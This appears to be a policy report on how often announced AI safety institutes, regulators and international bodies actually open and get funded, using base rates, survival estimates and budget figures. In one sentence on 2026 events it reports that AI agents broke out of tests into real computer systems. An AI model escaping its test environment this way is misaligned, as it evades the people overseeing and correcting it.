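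In *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation*, McDougall (2026) gave three reasons for not going ahead with audit reform legislation: some of the reforms would raise costs for business, parliamentary time was short, and the need for major reform was "less pressing than it was" because the existing regulator had improved. Gill accepts the last point only in part. The regulator had dealt with more than half of Kingman's recommendations, but it still depended on voluntary payments from the industry for nearly 40 per cent of its income and could punish company directors only if they were accountants. Gill also notes that the government had found parliamentary time to create a football regulator.

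The government still says it will put the existing council on a statutory footing when time allows. That is a separate, pending promise about an older body, like the one Britain made about its AI Security Institute. Meanwhile, the council has kept its tasks on the old terms. Letters released in November 2026 showed that the Treasury wants it to keep regulating actuaries under a voluntary arrangement and has ruled out a statutory one for now (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury rules out statutory regulation of actuaries and keeps FRC in charge*).

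Both British cases had a stopgap, so a stopgap alone can't explain why only one regulator was built. The difference may be that delay threatened embryo researchers' work. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban it, and the bill failed only because it ran out of time. A licensing law offered the researchers a way to continue. Audit firms supported reform but could carry on without it.

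### What separated fast from slow

The embryology authority opened nine months after its law passed, the consumer bureau after twelve months and the Office of Technology Assessment after fifteen. The privacy board opened five years after its second law passed, and the Chemical Safety Board took a little over seven years.

A recent crisis doesn't explain the difference. The bodies promised after Bhopal, the 2001 attacks, the 2008 financial crash and Carillion include the fastest American body, the two slowest and the one that was never built. A crisis seems to help a body get into a law or a ministerial speech, but its effect fades before anyone has to fund it.

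It is more useful to ask how many further decisions the law leaves to people who may not want the body. The Chemical Safety Board needed Congress to fund it and the president to nominate members, and neither had a deadline. The consumer bureau had money, a deadline and a parent department from the start, so its case can't show which mattered most. The technology office had no guaranteed income and waited thirteen months for its first money, but its sponsor was Congress, which also controlled the budget.

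Before a bill to create an AI regulator passes, a forecaster can check whether it sets a date for establishing the regulator and names a source of funds. If the bill says only that the regulator "shall be established", the regulator would be in a similar position to the Chemical Safety Board in 1990.

### Data protection authorities

Data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law, provide a much larger sample. A privacy law that calls for an authority is a promise with a known date, and the country is counted even if the authority never opens. These authorities also resemble AI regulators more than accident investigators do, because they supervise companies that handle data.

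Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar, keeps a table of countries with data privacy laws that records which authority each law provides for and whether the government has appointed it. *Global Data Privacy 2021* (Greenleaf 2021) listed 145 countries, 12 of which had laws that provided for no specialised authority. By Greenleaf's count, 120 of the other 133 countries, or about 90 per cent, had established the authority their law promised.

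In Africa, 15 of 32 countries with data protection instruments had yet to set up or appoint an authority, according to a count cited in *Independence of data protection authorities in Africa*. The count probably dates from around 2020, because *2020 Ends a Decade of 62 New Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf and Cottier, 2020) found 31 African Union members with such laws that January. By April 2026, 44 countries had laws and 37 had operational authorities, according to *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a tracker from CIPIT at Strathmore University in Kenya. A report by the payments company Yellow Card put the figures at 45 and 39 the same month, according to *Businesses face compliance surge as 45 African countries enact data laws* (Akintaro, 2026).

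| Count | Countries with a law | Authorities set up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, about 2020 | 32 | 17 | 53% |
| World, February 2021 | 133 whose law provides for an authority | 120 | 90% |
| Africa, April 2026 (CIPIT) | 44 | 37 | 84% |
| Africa, April 2026 (Yellow Card) | 45 | 39 | 87% |

The African figures suggest that many missing authorities were delayed rather than abandoned. CIPIT's count has 20 more authorities than the earlier one but only 12 more countries with laws. Even if all 12 newer laws had produced an authority, at least eight of the 15 missing authorities must have opened in about six years. This assumes that both counts used the same standard and that no authority closed in between.

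Individual countries show what causes the lag. Brazil approved its data protection law in 2018, but by early 2020 the government had still not created the authority, according to IAPP's *Global Legislative Predictions 2020*. The authority's directors did not take up their posts until that November, two months after the law came into force, according to OneTrust's *Global Privacy Laws 2020*. Uganda could not afford a separate authority when its law took effect in 2019, so a department of the state IT agency did the job. Its director, Stella Alibateese, said in Biometric Update's *Africa's nascent data protection community members share their vision* that the work was overdue and could not wait.

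Uganda's solution is common, but it can make an authority less independent. Data Protection Africa's *How independent are African data protection authorities?* (2023) found that all 36 African laws then in place provided for an authority. Only 16 of the 36 countries analysed had one that was clearly independent in structure, meaning that it neither sat inside another public body nor took instructions from one. The others would probably find it harder to investigate their own governments.

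The 90 per cent figure is probably too generous for AI. It covers only laws that passed, so it leaves out every privacy bill that failed. Governments also had an outside reason to set up an authority, because the EU considers whether a country has a working, independent one before it lets personal data flow there freely. No comparable reward exists for opening an AI regulator. The figure is also a snapshot that mixes decades-old authorities with laws passed the year before. *172 countries with data privacy laws* (Greenleaf, 2025) added 27 countries to the total, and the newest of those have had little time to appoint anyone.

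### How often American agencies end

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress for more than twenty years on subjects from acid rain to missile defence and published about 750 reports before it closed. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to cut government, and the following year they removed the office's budget of about $20 million. They never repealed the law that created the office, so it still has a legal basis.

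Political scientists long treated such closures as rare. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the agencies inside American executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 that existed in 1923, 27 (15 per cent) had disappeared by 1973. Kaufman concluded that agencies were very durable, though not immortal.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that comparing lists of agencies from two different years misses most closures. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears in neither of Kaufman's lists. His sample therefore has the same survivorship bias as a directory of AI institutes. Kaufman also left out independent agencies, which may be more likely to close than those inside a department.

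Lewis instead used the US Government Manual, an official directory with an appendix of abolished agencies, to list every agency created between 1946 and 1997. Of the 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. Lewis's article gives this share as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, which is the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

The definition of an ending explains part of the gap between Lewis's and Kaufman's results. Lewis counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. An agency that had only changed its name or moved whole into a larger one did not count. Many of the 251 agencies lost their separate identity while another office carried on their duties.

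Lewis estimated the hazard rate, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then, to find out what made endings more likely. The main model covers 251 endings over 6,477 agency-years (one for each year that an agency was observed), an average risk of 3.9 per cent a year. If the risk stayed constant, 89 per cent of new agencies would survive three years and 67 per cent would survive ten, compared with roughly 92 per cent of international organisations that survive ten years.

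An agency's yearly risk of ending rose by about 67 per cent when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation. The risk more than tripled when one party had controlled the presidency and Congress at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, although Kaufman had found no difference. Statutory agencies may also have had broader support from the start, so the statute itself may not explain the whole difference.

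The technology office shows the limits of these averages. It closed even though it had a statute and government was divided, a condition under which Lewis found agencies to be safer. Because it belonged to Congress, a new majority there could cut off its funding whether or not the president wanted it closed.

The rates may not apply to many AI bodies, because Lewis excluded advisory boards, research agencies and offices too small for the directory, which might have ruled out many AI safety institutes. The American institute would count as a survivor under Lewis's rules because it stayed inside NIST. It survived without a statute under a president and Congress from the other party, conditions in which Lewis found agencies especially likely to be terminated.

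An agency's risk of being abolished also changes with age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied American agencies from the same period and rejected the old belief that an agency gets steadily safer with age. They argue that politicians abolish an agency only after learning how it performs, so the risk can rise during its early years before it falls. An AI body that passes a three-year test may therefore still have its riskiest years ahead.

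## How long it takes and how much money arrives

Most announced institutes open, but a forecaster also has to estimate how many will be open within six months or two years. Averaging the delays of the bodies that have already opened gives an estimate of the delay that is too low.

The average delay leaves out bodies that haven't opened, because they have no opening date. If a government announces two offices on the same day, and one opens after three months while the other is still not open after two years, the average delay is three months.

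Recent announcements make the problem worse. A count made in December 2026 can include the delay for a body announced that June only if the body opened within six months. The delays for slower bodies announced that month will be included only if someone repeats the count years later.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

Medical researchers had the same problem with patients who were still alive when a study ended. In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a solution, now called the Kaplan-Meier estimate. It counts each pending institution until the last date its status is known, then drops it without assuming that it opened or failed.

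In an example with five announced bodies, three opened, after 3, 6 and 12 months, and the other two were still pending when last observed, at 8 and 20 months. At each opening, the forecaster counts the bodies that were still waiting and under observation just beforehand, finds the fraction that did not open, and multiplies the running product by that fraction.

| Month | Event | Bodies waiting just before | Share not yet open afterwards |
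|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One opens | 5 | 0.8 |
| 6 | One opens | 4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | Last observation of a pending body | 3 | 0.6 |
| 12 | One opens | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | Last observation of a pending body | 1 | 0.3 |

The share of bodies not yet open is the product of (1 − d/n) over all the opening dates so far, where d is the number of bodies that open on a date and n is the number waiting just before it. Here that is 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.3, so an estimated 70 per cent of such bodies open within 12 months.

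The naive estimate is that three of the five bodies, or 60 per cent, had opened by month 12. This counts the body last observed at month 8 as unopened at month 12, although its status then is unknown. The estimated delay also depends on the method. The median delay is six months among the three bodies that opened, but the Kaplan-Meier median is 12 months, because that is when the estimated share not yet open first falls to half or below.

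The method assumes that a body that drops out of observation is as likely to open later as the bodies that remain. This is reasonable if the body dropped out only because its government announced it recently, but not if the pending bodies are harder to set up, such as those that need a treaty.

### Why a cancelled body is not a pending one

A cancelled body violates that assumption because it has no chance of opening later. Statisticians call cancellation a competing outcome, an event that rules out the one being forecast.

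Suppose the sponsors of the body last observed at month 8 had cancelled it that month. The correct calculation then tracks the shares of bodies that are open, cancelled and waiting. After month 6, 40 per cent are open and 60 per cent are waiting. The cancellation moves one of the three waiting bodies, or 20 percentage points, to "cancelled". The opening at month 12 moves half of the remaining 40 points to "open", which leaves 60 per cent open, 20 per cent cancelled and 20 per cent waiting. Treating the cancelled body as pending would leave the estimate of the share open at 70 per cent.

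Treating a cancelled institution as still pending can inflate the estimated share that eventually open. Of the six older regulators and review bodies, five began work 15, 25, 45, 61 and 86 months after the promise, counting the American privacy board from the 2007 law that made it independent. The British government cancelled the sixth, a planned audit regulator, after 82 months. If a forecaster treats the audit regulator as pending, the Chemical Safety Board is the only body left waiting at month 86, and the estimate jumps to 100 per cent when it opens. The correct figure is five out of six, or 83 per cent.

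### Median delays by type of promise

The next table applies these methods to the cases with known dates, as of early December 2026 or the latest reliable count. The median is the time it took for half of the announced bodies to open, where the total includes bodies that never opened.

| Type of promise | Sample | Opened | Cancelled | Pending | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute that a government can create alone | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 7 months |
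| National authorities under the EU AI Act | 27 | 10 | 0 | 17 | Over 26 months |
| Regulator promised by a government that needs a law | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Not reached |
| International AI body | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 18 months |
| Company board | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 to 8 months |
| Older regulators and review bodies | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 45 months |

Japan opened its institute about two months after announcing it. The United States took about three months, South Korea six, Britain and Canada seven, and France eight. Germany's institute has opened but has not been shown to be operational, so it counts here as pending after almost six months. Australia's also counts as pending, after about a year. An estimated 85 per cent of such institutes open within eight months.

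It is debatable whether the two institutes counted as pending have already opened. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Australia's institute among the supporters of a British research project, which suggests it exists in some form. Counting either institute as open would lower the median to six months.

These delays cover only the time until an institution opens, and useful work can take much longer. Canada's institute opened seven months after it was announced, but its earliest confirmed paper dates from 2026, at least 20 months after the announcement.

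By the end of July 2026, 26 months after EU ministers adopted the Act, ten of the 27 member states had designated both kinds of authority. Since that is fewer than half, the median time to designate both must be longer than 26 months.

For regulators that need a new law, the sample is too small to support a median. None of the four that governments promised has opened. Canada's plan for an AI and Data Commissioner ended after 31 months, and none of the other three promises is that old. Applying the method mechanically would therefore imply that every promised regulator is cancelled by month 31, based on one Canadian bill. The older bodies are a better guide to timing. Their median delay was 45 months from the promise, but 15 months from the law for the five that got one. Much of the wait can come before the law passes, so a forecaster should estimate the remaining delay afresh when it does.

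The international median is also less reliable than it looks. The Global Partnership on AI opened after 18 months and the UN's scientific panel had its members after 17, but neither needed countries to ratify a treaty. The two pending bodies do, and they have waited 16 and 27 months so far. Eighteen months is therefore a fair guess for a partnership or a UN panel, but probably much too short for a treaty organisation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which needed a treaty, took just under four years.

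The median delay for company boards is a range because we know only the year in which the DeepMind and Axon boards started. Among the boards that opened, delays run from none for OpenAI's committee to 23 months for Meta's board.

### Whether governments meet their own deadlines

An announcement often includes a date, and forecasters need to know how reliable that date is. The best evidence on AI comes from the United States, where researchers have checked orders and laws one requirement at a time.

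In late 2022, a Stanford team searched public documents for evidence that agencies had carried out a 2019 executive order on AI leadership, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho 2023), the conference version of the study, divides the three texts into 45 requirements. The team confirmed that agencies had carried out about 27 per cent of them and found that agencies had missed the deadline for another 16 per cent. It could not determine whether the remaining 58 per cent had been carried out. The paper puts the number carried out at 11, but 12 fits its percentages better.

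Agencies met none of the four requirements that had deadlines in the AI in Government Act. The White House budget office issued its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months late. Agencies were then supposed to publish plans based on that guidance, but only five of the 41 examined had done so. The Energy Department's plan listed "None" under every heading.

One requirement the government did meet was to create an AI centre inside the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing. The centre promotes the use of AI rather than overseeing it, but it is another case of a government opening a unit inside an existing agency fairly easily.

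Agencies did much better under President Biden's order of October 2023. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* followed the order's 150 requirements. The tracker examined 21 requirements that were due within 90 days. After that period, the White House said agencies had completed all 21, and the researchers could confirm 11 (52 per cent). After 180 days, they could confirm 49 of 69 (71 per cent).

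Agencies may have met requirements that outsiders can't confirm. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) reports that Congress's audit office, which can ask agencies for internal records, checked 13 requirements on AI management and hiring and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them. The order's true implementation rate was therefore probably higher than the tracker's figure, although the 13 requirements were not a random sample.

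Wang and colleagues also looked at a later deadline, for agencies to publish plans for governing their own use of AI. Of the 24 main federal agencies, 19 (79 per cent) published on time and the other five did so within weeks. With 11 other large agencies included, 30 of 35 (86 per cent) had published by October 2024, compared with 12 per cent for the plans required under the 2019 order. The researchers call this a significant improvement, though the plans varied widely in detail.

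Agencies also had to name a chief AI officer within 60 days, and all 24 main agencies named one. But across the government, 89 per cent of the officers whose names were public already had another senior job, such as chief information officer, and only one agency had hired someone from outside government. In their 2025 budgets, 65 per cent of agencies did not specifically ask Congress for AI money. Apart from the Defense Department, which asked for $435 million, those that did ask requested an average of $270,000 to support the officer's work.

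President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and Stanford HAI stopped updating its tracker. Any requirements still unfinished that day were cancelled rather than delayed. A forecaster who had looked only at how quickly agencies were completing requirements would have expected them to finish the rest.

American agencies have a poor record on deadlines outside AI too. *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015) examined deadlines that Congress had set for agencies to propose or finish regulations between 1995 and 2014. Agencies met between 46 and 51 per cent of them, depending on which deadlines are included. R Street, the think tank that published the study, gives the count as about 1,400 missed out of 2,684 in *Regulation deadlines created by Congress are meaningless, report says*.

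Agencies met nearly 80 per cent of the deadlines set by courts. Atherley argues that this is because courts can enforce their own deadlines, while Congress cannot in practice sue an agency that ignores one and has little time to check. Court deadlines may also be easier to meet, because judges often set them after years of delay, when much of the work is done. Even so, it makes sense to ask who could act on a missed deadline. The European Commission can enforce the AI Act's deadline for national authorities, but there is no clear sign that it has acted against anyone.

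Writing a regulation is a different task from opening an office, so the rate of about one half doesn't apply directly. Many of the failures happened because legislators set deadlines that were already doubtful given the past record, and that reason may apply better. Atherley found that Congress often demanded action within two years of passing the law, while existing research showed that agencies took an average of 500 to 600 days to finish a regulation after proposing it.

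### What happens to election pledges

Parties also promise new bodies in their election manifestos, and political scientists have studied how often parties keep manifesto promises in general. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) compared 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries. It counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could later check whether it had been fulfilled.

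Parties that entered government kept 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges at least partly, or 59 per cent. Yet in 31 of the 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that politicians try to keep their promises. These figures come from a preprint. The published version, by Thomson and colleagues, covers more than 20,000 pledges and also challenges the common view that parties break their promises.

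The 59 per cent includes 755 pledges to leave something as it was, and parties kept 89 per cent of those. They kept 56 per cent of pledges to change something, the relevant kind for a new institution.

British governments, all single-party majorities in this sample, kept 86 per cent of their pledges at least partly. The odds of keeping a pledge were about a third as high in a majority coalition as in a single-party majority government. Within coalitions, the prime minister's party was more likely than its partners to keep its pledges. But a party was not significantly more likely to keep a pledge when it also held the relevant ministry, so the enthusiasm of an AI minister from a junior coalition party may be weaker evidence than it seems that an institution will be built.

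The British rate would have been a misleading guide to Labour's 2024 pledge to regulate the most powerful AI models. Labour won a single-party majority, but more than two years later it has not introduced a bill. The rate misleads partly because these studies judge a government over its whole term, and Labour's has not ended. It also gives credit for partial success and covers every kind of promise, including tax changes and small administrative steps, while creating a new regulator with its own powers is among the harder promises to keep.

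### Pledged, requested, appropriated and spent

A funding figure for a new body can refer to any of four stages. A minister pledges money in a speech or a plan. A ministry or a president requests it in a budget. A legislature appropriates it, which gives the body legal permission to spend it. The body then spends it, and the amount appears in accounts after the end of the year. Each figure can be much smaller than the one before, and journalists often don't say which one they are quoting.

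Britain's institute is the best funded of those with published figures. The government pledged an initial £100 million for the taskforce in April 2023. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues recorded this money as lasting until 2030, or about £14 million a year. The AI Security Institute now puts its funding at £66 million a year, far more than the first announcement implied.

The latest detailed figure is slightly higher. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a budget document from the British science ministry, shows £69.0 million for the institute in that financial year, up from an initial £66 million. This is planned research spending, and the ministry says the table containing it is not a firm commitment.

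In the same table, the institute appears to have spent nothing in 2024–25. According to a note, it "was established at the start of 2025-26", but it had opened in November 2023 and was testing models throughout 2024. Most likely, 2025–26 was the first year the institute had its own line in the research budget. Someone using only this document would date the institute 17 months too late and conclude that it had spent nothing on research before then.

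The institute's annual funding may fall slightly after 2025–26. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the institute would receive £240 million as part of a plan to expand the use of AI. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* later confirmed the sum in research budgets for 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly over the four years, that is £60 million a year, 13 per cent below the 2025–26 plan even before inflation. The ministry could still add money, as it did in 2025–26.

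The institute has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations staff. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute was evaluating the newest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### A small American budget and a large request

The American institute started with $10 million for 2024–25 and about a dozen staff, according to Araujo and colleagues. Its budget has barely changed since, although several documents suggest otherwise.

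Congress agreed to provide "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*. NIST could therefore have given the centre less than $10 million without defying Congress. In April 2026, U.S. House members (2026) described the funding more firmly, writing to colleagues that Congress had given NIST $55 million for AI work the year before, "with $10 million allocated" to the centre.

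NIST appears to have provided roughly the full amount. *NIST Budget Update*, a June 2026 presentation by the agency's budget officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), lists the centre's current funding as $11.0 million and the administration's request to Congress for the 2027 financial year as $28.0 million, about two and a half times as much. The extra money would pay for, among other things, testing commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological risks and studying Chinese models.

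The $28.0 million was a request, and as of June Congress had not finished the budget. The request would also cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by 14 per cent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and a House version would cut them slightly more. The centre's increase would have to come from this smaller total, which gives other parts of NIST a reason to resist it. Until Congress appropriates the money, $11 million is the safer figure to use.

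### What is known about the other bodies

The figures for most other governments are older and less complete. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues gave early sums for Canada, Singapore and the EU AI Office, and described the funding of the Japanese and French institutes as unclear. The figures for Singapore and the AI Office were setup funding rather than annual budgets. Singapore's also dates from 2022, two years before its Digital Trust Centre became the country's safety institute.

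| Body | Early money | Latest figure | Staff | Published findings on models, or used a power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £100m pledged, 2023 | £69.0m planned, 2025–26 | Over 100 technical staff | Yes |
| US institute | $10m for 2024–25 | $11.0m in 2026; $28.0m requested for 2027 | About 12 in 2024 | Yes |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m for setting up | Not confirmed | 36 in its evaluation unit, July 2026 | Yes |
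| Canada | C$50m pledged, 2024 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None confirmed |
| Singapore | $37m for setting up, 2022 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None confirmed |
| Japan | Unclear in 2024 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None confirmed |
| France | Unclear in 2024 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None confirmed |
| South Korea | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None confirmed |
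| Australia | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None confirmed |
| Germany | Existing capacity in two agencies | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None confirmed |

Many of these institutes are part of larger bodies whose accounts may not list the institutes' costs separately, so a missing figure is weak evidence that an institute has no money.

The headcounts are also hard to compare. The British figure covers technical specialists, while the EU figure covers only the unit that evaluates models and leaves out AI Office staff who work on copyright, standards and the rest of the Act. Britain's institute has almost three times as many technical specialists as the 36 people Stan reported in the EU unit, though it lacks the AI Office's legal powers.

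### Whether early money predicts later work

The evidence is mixed on whether bodies that start with more money are more likely to publish test results or use their powers later. Early funding is known for five of the ten bodies, and three of those five have published findings about particular models or used a formal power. None of the other five is confirmed to have done either.

Whether an institute's budget is known is a better guide to whether it produces results than the size of that budget. The American institute had the smallest of the five budgets and still published findings on models, while Canada's and Singapore's started with more and have no confirmed findings of that kind. The comparison is rough because the American money was for about a year and some of the other sums were meant to last longer. A government that publishes its institute's budget may also be more willing to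 publish its test results, so openness may explain the pattern better than money.

Access to models fits these cases better than funding does. The British and American institutes had agreements with leading developers to test their models, and the AI Office can legally demand information. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes have no confirmed comparable arrangement. Money affects how much an institute can do, since testing more than 30 models takes specialists and computing power, but even a well-funded institute can't test an unreleased model if the developer won't share it.

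A larger budget also doesn't guarantee that an institution will publish its results. In the same month that NIST officials presented the request for $28.0 million, the administration reportedly told the American centre to pause its public reports on AI models. A forecaster using the budget request would have expected more published evaluations in the second half of 2026, when the reported pause was in effect.

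## How far to discount a new announcement

A forecaster can turn the record of earlier promises into a probability for a new one in five steps.

1. Write down a stage and a date. Someone can later settle "operational by 31 December 2028", but people can argue for years over "will it happen?"
2. Read the text to see what its signatories commit to, and work out who must act to keep the promise.
3. Take the rate for promises of that type, corrected for the small number of cases.
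4. Adjust the rate for features an outsider can check: a legal basis, money that a legislature has voted, a named head, a parent body, and the consent of the states or companies to be overseen.
5. Revise the figure whenever the body passes a stage or misses a date.

Before any adjustment, the discount is about 28 percentage points for an institute that a ministry can open on its own and about 90 for a regulator that needs a new law.

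### Estimating a rate from a handful of cases

Dividing successes by cases gives misleading answers when there are few cases. None of the four regulators that governments promised has opened, but that doesn't make such a regulator impossible. A common correction, which uses a starting assumption called the Jeffreys prior, adds half a success and half a failure to the record, so the estimate for s successes in n cases is (s + 0.5)/(n + 1). For zero out of four, the estimate is 0.5/5, or 10 per cent. For EU states, nine of 27 had named both kinds of AI authority by June 2026, so the estimate is 9.5/28, or about 34 per cent.

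The method also gives a range for the underlying rate. After s successes in n cases, the forecaster's uncertainty about that rate follows a beta distribution with parameters s + 0.5 and n − s + 0.5. For the EU states, the middle 95 per cent of that distribution runs from roughly 18 to 52 per cent. A spreadsheet's inverse beta function can calculate this range.

| Type of promise | Opened or completed so far | Estimate | 95% interval |
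|---|---|---|---|
| Institute that a government can create alone | 6 of 8 | 72% | 41–94% |
| National authorities under the EU AI Act, June 2026 | 9 of 27 | 34% | 18–52% |
| Regulator promised by a government that needs a law | 0 of 4 | 10% | 0–44% |
| Body proposed by individual legislators | 0 of 7 | 6% | 0–29% |
| International AI body | 2 of 4 | 50% | 12–88% |
| Company board | 6 of 7 | 81% | 50–98% |

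Pending bodies count as not yet open, so each estimate covers only the time that has passed, and some will rise. The choice of prior also matters when there are few cases. An older rule, (s + 1)/(n + 2), leaves the estimate for the EU states at 34 per cent but raises the one for the promised regulators from 10 to 17 per cent.

The central estimate is the right number for a bet on whether one new body will be built. The interval shows how firmly the record supports that estimate, and so how far good evidence about the particular case should move it.

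Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the cases were independent. All 27 EU states knew the Commission had proposed postponing much of the AI Act, and all were waiting for the same technical standards. If one cause delayed ten states, those ten delays are hardly better evidence than a single delay.

Statisticians allow for links between cases by counting n linked cases as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between any two outcomes. If r were only 0.1, the 27 states would provide as much information as 7.5 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 9 to 68 per cent. The true correlation is unknown. The safety institutes are linked too, since several governments followed the British and American examples during the same wave of interest.

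### Multiplying the remaining stages

When no past rate covers the whole path from an announcement to a working office, the forecaster has to multiply the probabilities of the separate stages. Suppose a body still needs a legal basis, money, staff and a first piece of work, in that order, and each step has an 80 per cent chance once the previous one has happened. The chance of completing all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 per cent. It rises to 51 per cent once the body has its legal basis, 64 per cent once it has money and 80 per cent once it has staff.

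The 72 per cent rate for ministry institutes already covers every step from the announcement to the first published work, so multiplying it by the chance of getting staff would count the same risk twice.

Multiplying average rates can also make the result too low. If half of announced bodies have determined sponsors and pass each of four stages 95 per cent of the time, and the other half have lukewarm sponsors and pass each stage 65 per cent of the time, the average for the first stage is 80 per cent. Applying that rate to all four stages gives about 41 per cent, but about 50 per cent of the bodies would get through, because most of those left after the early stages have determined sponsors. The rate for each stage should therefore come from bodies that passed the previous one.

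### Adjusting for the details

Adjustments are easier to control in odds than in percentages. A 72 per cent chance is odds of 2.6 to 1. If a minister has announced an institute without naming a head, a budget or an opening date, a forecaster might halve the odds to 1.3 to 1, which is 57 per cent.

Nobody has measured how much each feature affects an AI body's chances of being built, so the size of the adjustment is a judgement. The record of older regulators suggests that, among the domestic features, funding approved by the legislature and a legal deadline deserve the most weight. For an international body, a government's refusal to approve it can outweigh everything else if the founding rules require that government's approval.

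Features also tend to occur together. A body with voted money usually has a parent department and often a head, so treating the three as independent evidence would overstate the chance that it gets built. If each feature doubled the odds, a 50 per cent chance would become 89 per cent. A feature that every body of the type shares, such as the parent department of a ministry's institute, should not count at all, because the starting rate already reflects it.

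The chance that an announced body will open by a given date also falls as time passes without an opening. Suppose a body has a 60 per cent chance of opening within two years, spread evenly over that time. If it doesn't open in the first year, that rules out 30 of the original 100 percentage points. The chance that it opens in the second year is then 30 out of the remaining 70, or 43 per cent.

### Any announcement fits several reference classes

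The choice of past cases can matter more than the arithmetic. The English logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that a single case belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency. A British plan for a new government unit could be grouped with institutes that a ministry can create alone, for which the estimate is 72 per cent, or with pledges by single-party British governments, 86 per cent of which were kept at least in part. A senator's proposal for an AI board could be grouped with the thousands of bills in Congress, under 2 per cent of which pass, or with the seven AI bodies that legislators proposed, for which the estimate is 6 per cent.

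Critics conclude that a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing the reference class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That rules out some bad choices, but the forecaster still has to decide when a class is too small to give reliable statistics.

A forecaster can limit the damage by choosing the reference class before working out its rate, preferring classes defined by who can stop the body, and trying a second defensible class to see how much the estimate changes. For the senator's board, the estimate changes from 2 to 6 per cent, which would change few decisions. If it changed from 10 to 80 per cent, the record would be nearly useless for that case, and the forecaster should say so.

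Someone who gives up on reference classes and judges a plan by its minister and budget is still comparing it with earlier ministers and budgets, but from memory rather than a written list.

### Whether 2026 broke with the past

A base rate also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and events in the autumn of 2026 gave some reason to doubt it. AI agents had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reported that technology executives were calling for regulation and that Senator Brian Schatz was warning that Congress should act before something "horrifying" happened.

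The federal government did not respond quickly to the industry's warnings, which PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described as running into "political intransigence". On 29 September, after a White House lunch with AI executives, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). When asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, President Trump said they were "outstanding people".

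The midterm elections of 3 November may also mark a break from past base rates. The new Congress doesn't sit until 3 January 2027, so it has no record on AI bodies yet.

A forecaster who is unsure whether the old record still applies can average the possibilities, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that 2026 changed American politics on AI, and that if it did, a proposal for a new federal AI body has a 40 per cent chance of becoming law by the end of 2028. If it did not, the old rate of 6 per cent applies. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 40, or about 16 per cent. Two people who disagree can then see whether they differ on the chance that politics changed or on the chance of passage if it did.

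Most of this increase applies to the chance that a law passes, because earlier crises did little to speed up the funding and appointments that came after a law passed.

Five proposals from that autumn show how the procedure works. Only the British one nearly meets the strict definition of an announcement used for the counts. The probabilities below are this report's own estimates, and they rely on judgement where the record is insufficient.

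### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with leaders and foreign ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. They ask companies to accept compulsory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of ability.

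The verb "explore" commits nobody to a new body.

The signatories include Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. That same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). An institution without the United States could still set standards, but it would struggle to verify what most of the leading developers do.

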